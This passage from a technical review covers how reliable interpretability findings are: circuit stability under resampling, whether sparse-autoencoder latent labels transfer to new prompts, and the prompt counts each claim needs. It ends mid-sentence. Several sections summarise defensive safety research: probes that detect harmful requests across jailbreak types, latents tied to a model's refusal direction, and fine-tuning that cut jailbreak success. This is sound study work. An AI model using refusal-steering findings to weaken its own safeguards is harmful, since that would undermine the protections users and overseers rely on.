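Researchers have tested the effect of resampling prompts more directly for circuits than for dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied methods that score each connection, or edge, between model components and keep the highest-scoring ones. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. They repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

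They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one circuit)

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, they have 26 distinct edges between them, so J is 14/26, or 0.54. Across all models and tasks, J averaged 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. It is surprising that J was lower for bootstrap datasets than for new ones, because scores averaged over a dataset should vary about as much between bootstrap datasets as between new datasets of the same size. The three averages also don't cover the same tasks, since the paraphrases leave out subject-verb agreement. The bootstrap result shows that circuits can change a good deal with the sample, but the comparison isn't good evidence that paraphrasing changes them less than resampling does.

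Much of the instability comes from the cut-off for including an edge in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation between prompts of about half its mean, and a commonly used fast approximation often had a standard deviation larger than its mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify strong edges, but edges near the cut-off will move in and out of the circuit from one sample of prompts to another. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if J averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

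The same check would work for latents chosen from a fixed dictionary. A researcher who picks the ten latents that best separate two kinds of prompt can resample the prompts, choose again and count how often each latent returns. This takes little compute, even if the dictionary took days to train, because it doesn't require training a new SAE.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They show that the scoring method causes some of the variation. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input from one prompt to another in small steps and averages the gradients, as if the activation moved equally far at each step. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients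 of 2 and 10. EAP-IG gives a score of 6 and CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, which is closer to the real change in the output. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

Circuits still differed between templates with better scoring. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model may use different circuits for the same task, depending on the wording. If so, resampling prompts from one template would make a circuit look reliable without testing whether it holds for other templates.

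However, two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the models' training text. The circuits had different edges, and even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different results. But the edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected the difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. Dictionaries need a similar test, because two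 dictionaries with few matching latents may still be useful on each other's prompts.

### Training on two halves of a pool

A split-half experiment would show how much of a dictionary depends on its prompts. The researcher randomly divides a prompt pool into two halves, A and B, and trains two SAEs on each half, one with seed 1 and one with seed 2. The four SAEs allow three kinds of comparison:

- Same prompts, different seeds (A1 with A2, and B1 with B2) measures the effect of the seed.
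- Different prompts, same seed (A1 with B1, and A2 with B2) measures the effect of the prompts, but the common starting weights may inflate the match.
- Different prompts, different seeds (A1 with B2, and A2 with B1) measures how many latents return when nothing is shared.

Suppose 40% of latents match when only the seed changes and 30% match when the prompts change too. Changing the prompts then lowers the match rate by 10 percentage points, and the other 60 points of mismatch would exist even with identical prompts. Without the seed-only control, a reader could easily mistake the 30% match rate for evidence that the pool of prompts is too small.

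The seed-only comparison can also help detect memorisation. If two SAEs with different seeds both stored the activations from half A, they would contain the same directions and match almost perfectly, but neither would match an SAE that had stored half B.

| Same prompts, different seeds | Different prompts, different seeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High match | High match | The latents return on new prompts of this kind |
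| High match | Low match | The SAEs memorised their prompts, or the pool is too small |
| Low match | Low match | The SAEs are undertrained, or many dictionaries fit equally well |

To find out how the match depends on sample size, the researcher would repeat this with halves of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 prompts. The batch size and the number of updates should be the same at every size, so that a larger pool doesn't also mean longer training. The researcher should exclude latents that never fire when calculating the match. Ten random splits at each size would mean training 160 SAEs, which would take less than a week on one graphics card at the speed that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

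If the prompts are made from templates, all prompts from the same template should go in the same half of the split. Otherwise the latents for the fixed opening words will return every time. Running the experiment twice, splitting once by template and once by individual prompt, would show how much of the match between the two sets of latents depends on shared wording.

Each half also serves as held-out data for the SAEs trained on the other. If the SAEs from A and B share few latents but reconstruct each other's prompts almost as well as their own, the pool is large enough for a claim about reconstruction but doesn't support one about individual latents. Even if the average match for the whole dictionary is low, a latent that returns in nine splits out of ten is a much better candidate for a feature of the model than one that appears in a single split.

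## Do a feature's label and its uses hold on new prompts?

Researchers usually label a latent after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Even if the latent appears in every split, its label can fit those texts and be wrong about others. Similarly, a latent used to detect harmful requests may catch them in one set of prompts but miss them in another.

### One direction with several meanings

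Researchers knew about this problem before SAEs became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons and other directions in BERT's activations by looking for a common theme among the sentences that activated each one most in each of several datasets. The top sentences from one dataset often had a clear theme, but the theme differed between datasets, so anyone who looked at only one dataset would have thought the direction had a single, simple meaning.

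They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, which each cover a narrow range of English sentences. If a direction responds equally to sport and to formal language, the texts that activate it most in a newspaper archive will be about sport, because the articles are all about equally formal. In a collection of letters that never mention sport, the texts that activate it most will be the formal ones. A label based on either collection would fit that collection but miss one of the two things the direction responds to.

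### Testing a description

Automated interpretation uses some examples to write a description of a latent and others to test it. This catches descriptions that fit only accidental details of the first few texts. But if both sets of examples come from the same corpus, they have the same gaps. Suppose 98% of the texts that activate a latent are recipes and 2% are computer code. Ten random examples have an 82% chance of including no code, so the description will probably mention only recipes. It would still be right about 98% of the activating texts in that corpus, but wrong about all of them in a collection of code.

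To find out how much the scores depend on the test itself, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 250 latents per experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They varied four things:

- Corpus: the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
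- Draw: five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that activated the latent most.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini as the model that writes the description.
- Paraphrase: three rewordings of the same description.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using four tests. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual strengths. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent. For purity, it checks whether the texts that activate the latent most strongly all fit the description.

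The results use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance of each latent's own score between conditions is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. An ICC near zero means that a latent's score under one condition gives almost no information about its score under another. The table gives the results for Pythia. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to zero.

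| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, though Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have helped the scores hold up. On Apertus, about nine of the ten latents that scored best on these tests were still in the top ten after a paraphrase. After a new draw of examples from the same corpus, the old and new top tens shared only about as many latents as expected by chance.

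A low ICC between corpora can arise because some latents respond to things that only one corpus contains. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, because both are general web text, yet the best latents for simulation also differed between them. The noise is easier to see in one latent whose five descriptions, from five draws, were nearly identical. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. With such similar descriptions, the variation in simulation scores must have come mainly from the test examples.

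The tests were also very small. Detection used ten texts that activate the latent and ten that don't, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation between latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, so the test could hardly rank them consistently even if every label held on new texts. The simulation result is harder to explain. The average over all 239 latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, but independent sampling should change it by only a few hundredths. Something else probably differed between the draws, so the effect of sampling alone may be smaller than it looks.

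It is also unclear how well these tests separate the texts used to write a description from the texts used to test it. Van der Ben and colleagues call the test texts held out, but they describe both the texts shown to the explainer and the positive texts in the detection test as the ten that most activate the latent. If these are the same ten, a description that is too narrow will still score well.

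They recommend repeating the evaluation on new draws and checking that the top latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This is a weak requirement for a top ten drawn from about 250 latents, because one shared latent is enough to pass. They give stronger evidence that we can learn little about an individual label from one score on one small sample than that the labels are wrong.

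### Recognising questions that have no answer

A latent can be useful even if nobody has described it well, so its uses need their own test. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained for the chat version of Gemma 2, and five datasets:

- SQuAD: a passage and a question that the passage may or may not answer.
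- IDK: questions in the same style from another source.
- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions, where the unanswerable ones come with a passage from a different example.
- Equations: an expression such as n × t, where the prompt may not give the value of t.
- Celebrities: a question about the age of a named person, who may or may not be famous.

One study searched 2,000 SQuAD examples for the latents that best predicted answerability at the last token. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the whole activation.

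Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few of the top latents matched the probe on IDK and did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent on the other datasets.

The reason the transfer failed is clearer at layer 20, where latents chosen on SQuAD generally did worse. When Heindrich and colleagues searched the BoolQ, equation and celebrity data directly, they found good latents for each, but not the ones chosen on SQuAD. So the dictionary contained useful latents that a researcher with only SQuAD labels would have missed. Choosing latents on BoolQ instead could give much worse results on the other datasets, even with the same number of examples.

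### Few labels and shifted data

If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer labelled examples and overfit less than one that uses thousands of raw activation values. This would be a good reason to use SAEs when prompts are few. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE probes are logistic regressions on the latents, usually 16 or 128 of them, whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The paper compares these probes with five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

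For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, so the test data didn't influence the choice. They did this first with only the standard methods and then with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. When they reduced the number of training examples, to as few as two, SAE probes were picked more often, but adding them didn't noticeably improve the average test score at any training set size.

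On shifted data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Both were trained on eight of the datasets and tested on altered versions of the prompts, which were translations, prompts with changed names, and two harder versions of standard language tests.

The clearest failure involved a latent that detected the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one. The description "mentions of living rooms" was reasonable for the English examples but broader than what the latent responded to.

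They also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the poor transfer. For three datasets, one language model described the eight latents in the probe, and another ranked them by how relevant they seemed to the task. Using only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. They concluded that the probe for the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight latents. The gains are small compared with the fall from 0.99 to 0.64.

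A latent can also be more useful than its label suggests. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that the dataset had marked as grammatical. On sentences where the vote of three language models contradicted the dataset's label, this latent agreed with the models more often than a logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels did. Across all sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse where the dataset's labels were right. The latent may respond to a different concept from the one the dataset labels.

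### Does poor transfer show that the dictionary is wrong?

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained probes to detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others. A linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used at least five SAE latents were nearly perfect on the kinds used in training but transferred less well. This was one of several reasons the team became less enthusiastic about SAE research.

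Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such experiments test whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE has broken activations into the right concepts. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier that uses a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one.

Even a perfect dictionary could fail. Suppose the activation for "living room" is e + s in English and f + s in French, where e and f are directions for the two phrases, s is a direction for the idea they share, and all three are at right angles. The dictionary has a latent for each. On English prompts, the latents for e and s always fire together, so both fit the labels equally well. A one-latent probe that uses s works perfectly in French, while one that uses e is no better than guessing. A linear probe that gives e and s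 equal weight still ranks French mentions of living rooms above texts with neither direction.

Marks is therefore right that poor transfer alone doesn't show that a dictionary is wrong, and the useful latents that the SQuAD search missed fit his argument. But poor transfer still counts against a claim about a particular latent. Someone who chose the latent for e would have a detector that fails in French, whatever else the dictionary contained.

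A member of the DeepMind team answered that a large gap is still bad for SAEs, because a good dictionary should have come closer on a task that matters. That is a fair judgement of usefulness, but the gap could also arise because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Marks would accept a test in which people decide which latents a classifier may use, based on what the latents mean. The ranking experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is similar, but uses a language model instead of a person, and the ranking helped only a little.

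### Web text, chat data and refusal

If the dictionary has no suitable latent, a better search won't help, and the text used to train the SAE may be the problem. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs could build this direction from a few latents. They trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using web text from the Pile for one and chat data for the other.

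The SAE trained on web text failed to reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was broad, and changing that latent controlled refusals less well than changing the direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better, and Kissane and colleagues report that it was also more useful for finding latents that steer refusal.

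A concept can be spread over many latents without harming reconstruction much. If 25 latents at right angles to each other contribute equally to the refusal direction, together they can reproduce it exactly, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with it. Changing one of them will have little effect on refusal.

The study gives a good reason to choose the right kind of text before collecting more, though it doesn't show how many conversations an SAE needs. Chat data should contain more refusals per token than web text, just as medical text mentions diseases more often. It may also contain more examples of what a refusal depends on, such as the request before it.

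Experiments by Smith and colleagues at DeepMind partly support this. They had first trained SAEs for a chat model on general text formatted as user messages. When they trained these SAEs further on real conversations, single latents became better at detecting harmful requests, though they still did worse than a linear probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference, even when the team repeated them. The kind of text seemed to matter more than whether the data included those particular prompts.

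Training text of the right kind could still be too narrow. A reader of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked what would happen if an SAE trained only on refusals. One of the researchers guessed that it might split the few concepts in the data into many overly specific latents, because it would have more latents than it needed. If that guess is right, a 16,384-latent dictionary trained on 100 prompts about one behaviour might have several latents that each respond to only a few prompts, and their labels could be convincing but fail on new prompts.

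### SAEs on unfamiliar prompts

A researcher may be able to tell that new prompts are unfamiliar before testing any labels. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typos, then trained SAEs on its activations from the same stories. Adding typos to new stories made more latents fire. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired at least once during a story than in the clean version.

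They combine the number and rarity of active latents with the reconstruction error in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it fires. The logarithm gives rare latents more weight. A latent with strength 1 adds about 4.6 if it fires on 1% of training examples and about 2.2 if it fires on 10%. The score rises when the SAE reconstructs an activation badly or uses latents that rarely fire in training.

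When half of the words had typos, the average energy rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. When 20% of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The score can probably show that a large set of new prompts differs from the training text, but a single slightly unusual prompt may get a normal score.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional latents as spurious concepts that the language model infers from unfamiliar input. But the model may represent the misspelled words sensibly, and the SAE may decompose those activations badly because it wasn't trained on any like them. Text with many different misspellings is also more varied, which could by itself activate more latents. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train a second SAE on text with typos, leaving the language model unchanged, and see whether the increase disappears.

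They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE that others had trained on chat data. Typos increased the number of active latents, and typos in only 5% of the words reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 66.7% to 51.0%. Successful jailbreaks also activated more latents than unsuccessful ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to make its latents on successful jailbreaks more like those on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 prompts not used for this training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

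So a use of SAE latents can carry over to new prompts even if nobody knows what the individual latents mean. But the new jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. The experiments also don't test labels, and they rely on SAEs with an L1 penalty, which can use more latents when an activation is unusual. A TopK SAE always uses the same number of latents, so a researcher would instead have to rely on its reconstruction error and on how often rare latents appear.

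### Finding the cause of a failure

To test whether a label carries over, a researcher should fix its wording and then measure its recall (how often the label is true when the latent fires) and precision (how often the latent fires when the label is true) on text from several new sources. The texts for recall should include weak activations as well as strong ones, and the researcher has to choose the texts for precision by their meaning, without looking at activations. On a mixture of English and French, the label of the "living room" latent might have high recall but would have low precision.

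A small set of labelled prompts from the new source is the most useful extra evidence for a latent that is supposed to detect something. The researcher can use half of them to choose a new latent and train a linear probe, then use the other half to compare both with the original latent.

| Original latent | Best latent chosen on the new prompts | Linear probe trained on the new prompts | Likely explanation |
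|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The use carries over to this source |
| Fails | Works | Works | The first search chose the wrong latent |
| Fails | Fails | Works | No single latent represents the concept well |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | This layer may not represent the concept in a simple way, or there are too few labels |

In the second case, the researcher can keep the dictionary and search again with prompts from both sources. In the third, training an SAE on a more suitable kind of text may help, as it did for refusal. If a latent works on one new source but fails on another, the researcher should state which kind of text it works on.

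A latent can also detect something without affecting what the model does. A researcher who claims that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour has to test that separately on prompts from the new source.

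## How many prompts does each kind of claim need?

A researcher has five prompts with a true statement and five with a false one, and searches a dictionary of 16,384 latents for one that separates them. The search could easily succeed even if no latent has anything to do with truth, because ten prompts are too few to rule out coincidences among so many candidates.

### Separation by chance

A latent separates the two groups perfectly if every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. Suppose the latent is unrelated to truth and its ten values are all different. The five highest values can then fall on the ten prompts in 252 equally likely ways. Two of these separate the groups, one with all the true statements highest and one with all the false statements highest, so the probability is 2/252, or 0.8%. Across the dictionary, about 130 latents would separate the groups by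 chance.

With n prompts in each group, the expected number of chance separations is

16,384 × 2 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n prompts out of 2n. With ten prompts in each group it is about 0.18, and with 15 it is about 0.0002. These averages hold even if the latents are correlated with one another.

Real latents are zero on most inputs, so many of their values tie. A latent that fires on fewer than five of the ten prompts can't separate the two groups perfectly, because both groups contain a zero. For a latent that fires on five or more, the probability of separating them by chance is still 2/252. If 1,000 of the 16,384 latents fire on at least half of the prompts, about eight rather than 130 will separate the groups by chance.

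However, ties also produce many weaker patterns that look convincing. A researcher might accept a latent that fires on three of the true statements and none of the false ones. A latent that fires on three of the ten prompts at random has a 1 in 12 chance of showing this pattern. If 1,000 latents each fire on exactly three prompts at random, about 83 will look like detectors of true statements.

The simplest remedy is to choose one latent and test it on fresh prompts. If its activations have no ties, an unrelated latent has a 1 in 252 chance of completely separating five new true statements from five new false ones in the same direction as before. The test is weaker if the researcher retests all 130 candidates, because the expected number that pass again by chance is about 0.5.

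Another remedy is to correct for the number of latents tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by that number, so at the usual 5% level a latent needs a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million. With ten prompts in each group, even a latent that separates the groups perfectly fails, because its p-value is 11 in a million. Each group needs at least 11 prompts for any latent to pass.

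*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected latents. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, that has similar correlations with the other latents but no link to the label. It then fits a regression on the real latents and the knockoffs together, and selects a latent only if its weight is sufficiently larger than its knockoff's. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents related to sentiment in Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a target of 10% false discoveries.

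The method needs more sentences than latents, so it covered only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 latents. It also approximates their values with a normal distribution, which fits poorly because the values are often exactly zero, so the real share of false discoveries could differ from 10%. At the 10% target, the selection rule can't pick fewer than ten latents, so it is unsuitable for a claim about a single latent.

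### What a perfect score is worth

After choosing a latent, the researcher has to estimate its accuracy on new prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score in a language-model evaluation. For answers that are right or wrong, this is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The formula relies on a large n. If a latent is right on 10 of 10 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the latent's accuracy is certain to be 100%.

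The Wilson interval is more suitable for small samples. Its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every answer is correct, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

| Correct answers on held-out prompts | Lower limit for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.84 |
| 35 of 35 | 0.90 |
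| 90 of 100 | 0.83 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 |

These limits come from the formula, not from experiments with SAEs. They assume that the prompts are independent and that the researcher chose the latent, its threshold and the number of prompts before the test.

Comparing two detectors usually takes more prompts than showing that one of them works. If a researcher runs a latent and a linear probe on the same prompts, Miller's formula for the number of prompts needed is, in its simplest form,

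n = (1.96 + 0.84)² v / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy that the test should detect and v is the variance, between prompts, of the difference in their scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points, which requires about 969 questions. For right-or-wrong answers, v is close to 1/9 when the two detectors disagree on one prompt in nine. With only 100 prompts, the smallest difference that the test would reliably detect is about 9 points.

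### Features that seldom fire

Random prompts are of little use for testing a rare feature. By the coverage formula given earlier, 100 random prompts of 20 tokens have only an 18% chance of containing a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000. The researcher needs prompts that contain the property and should find them by meaning, for example with a keyword search or by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the latent's activations. A researcher who picks prompts because the latent fires on them can't measure how often it misses the property.

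Such a test also needs prompts without the property, often many more of them. Suppose the latent fires on all 20 prompts that contain the property and on none of 100 others. The upper Wilson limit for its false-alarm rate is then 3.7%. If the property occurs in one prompt in 1,000, this limit allows about 37 false alarms for every correct detection. To show that false alarms are no more common than correct detections, the researcher would need to find no false alarms on about 3,800 prompts without the property.

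### Tokens from the same prompt

A researcher who scores a latent on every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, has 2,000 scores, but scores from the same prompt tend to be similar. If the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt is ρ, then for estimating an average, G prompts of m tokens carry as much information as

Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tokens. With ρ = 0.3 the denominator is 6.7, so the 2,000 tokens are worth about 300 independent ones. Using longer prompts would hardly help, because at this correlation no prompt can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent tokens. Even 100 very long prompts would be worth at most 333.

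The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and researchers should estimate it for their own scores. Miller's clustered standard error takes account of it automatically:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tokens i and j from the same prompt, where s is a token's score and s̄ is the average score. For example, if there are four prompts with two tokens each, and a latent is right on both tokens in two prompts and wrong on both in the other two, the ordinary standard error is 0.19 and the clustered one is 0.26.

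Miller measured the effect of clustering on three evaluations of Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were equivalent to about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM asks each mathematics question in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The correction can vary this much between model evaluations, but its size for an SAE latent can't be inferred from these results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations for tables of individual scores.

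When prompts come from templates, the researcher should group the scores by template, which may leave a very small sample. Suppose a latent's accuracy on five templates, with 20 prompts each, is 0.95, 0.90, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.90, for an average of 0.87. If the researcher treats all 100 prompts as independent, the margin of error is about 0.07. But for a claim about new templates, the sample size is five, and the margin is about 0.19 using the t-distribution, which allows for such a small sample. More prompts from the same five templates would hardly reduce this margin. Miller's clustered formula is unreliable with so few groups.

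### Converting activations into prompts

Training a dictionary takes far more text than testing one latent. At the two larger training budgets that Koriagin and colleagues tried, a dictionary with 16,384 latents needed about 20 million unique activations to come close to its best reconstruction. That is a million prompts of 20 tokens, or about 29,000 ordinary documents of 700 tokens. If the 20-token prompts all share an eight-token opening, each adds only 12 new activations, so it takes about 1.7 million of them.

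Good reconstruction may be a stricter standard than some claims need. Koriagin and colleagues also used SAEBench to evaluate 24 of their dictionaries, trained on between 5 million and 640 million unique activations. Probing accuracy hardly changed over this range, and automated interpretation scores stayed high. But even the smallest training set, at 5 million activations, would take 250,000 prompts of 20 tokens.

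The earlier section's ratio of about 1,200 activations per latent gives almost no guidance on how far to shrink a dictionary for a small pool of prompts. A pool of 500 prompts with 50 tokens each has at most 25,000 unique activations, which would be enough for about 20 latents at that ratio. However, the smallest dictionary in the experiments behind that ratio had 16,384 latents, and the smallest set of activations was 40 times as large as this pool. The experiments also allowed an average of 32 latents to be active on each token, which is more than a 20-latent dictionary contains.

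Some uses don't require near-optimal reconstruction. O'Neill and Bui ranked attention heads fairly well with only about seven training vectors per latent, though they could check the ranking against known circuits.

### Using a small pool only for testing

A researcher with 100 prompts usually does better using an SAE already trained on billions of tokens, such as one from Gemma Scope, and saving the prompts for choosing and testing latents. The number of prompts needed then depends on the claim, not on the number of weights in the SAE.

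For example, the researcher could choose a latent on 40 prompts and test it on the other 60. Forty prompts are more than enough to find a latent that separates the groups perfectly, but barely enough to identify one that is right 80% of the time. If all 16,384 latents gave random yes-or-no answers, about 1.5 of them on average would match at least 32 of the 40 labels. But such a latent would have less than a one in 500,000 chance of matching at least 48 of the 60 test labels. If the chosen latent matches 48, its true accuracy is probably between 68% and 88%.

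This plan fails if the dictionary has no suitable latent, as happened with the dictionary trained on web text and the refusal direction. The small pool can reveal that problem but can't fix it. Nested cross-validation would use the 100 prompts more efficiently than a single split, but the procedure is more complicated.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the same approach on a larger scale. They took public SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, used 7,063 prompts to select latents for 11 tasks, and measured the effects of changing those latents on 1,755 other prompts. Their main result is that a latent's association with a behaviour doesn't in general determine the effect of changing it.

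The reason is the same as in the earlier example of two units that copy one input. If two parts of an activation always change together, no number of prompts can show which part the output depends on. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. This limit matters most for small pools, since n activations can vary in at most n − 1 directions. One activation from each of 100 prompts leaves at least 2,205 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B unexplored. Researchers with access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in any direction, or make the change and observe the result.

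When Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed. A linear probe was right in only 17–35%. The probe may have done worse than guessing because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent fires only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues afterwards picked an example in which Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent with the highest discovery score hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

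### Stopping early

Researchers often check their results during a test and stop when the results seem clear. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a fixed number of prompts, so someone who keeps checking until the interval passes a target will make false claims more than 5% of the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, solves this problem with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every trial. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value.

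One way to construct the sequence resembles a series of bets. To test whether the true average score could be m, start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each trial by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where Y is the score, between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If it does reach 20, the researcher can therefore rule out m.

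In Asiaee's experiments, even an explanation that always agreed with the network needed 64 trials to certify agreement of at least 0.90, and 125 trials for 0.95. The figure of 64 follows almost entirely from the limit of 0.5 on λ. With m = 0.9, each success multiplies the capital by at most 1.05, so reaching 20 takes at least 62 successes. A simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how little the scores vary, needed 889 trials for 0.90 and 4,172 for 0.95.

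The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of candidates searched. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents, the capital must reach about 328,000 instead of 20, which takes about 260 perfect trials. The researcher can test all the latents on the same prompts if the test only reads their activations. If the test involves changing each latent and observing the effect, the researcher must run the model separately for each one.

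A certified score applies only to the kind of test that produced it. In a small image classifier, Asiaee swapped the values of some internal units between two images and checked whether a reduced network still agreed with the original. One reduced network agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee tested reduced networks and circuits, not SAE latents, but the method applies to any score between 0 and 1.

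### The distance from the threshold

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a lower limit on the cost of such tests. Suppose the claim is that a success rate is above τ, and its true value is μ. If the researcher accepts an error rate of α, any test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D trials, where

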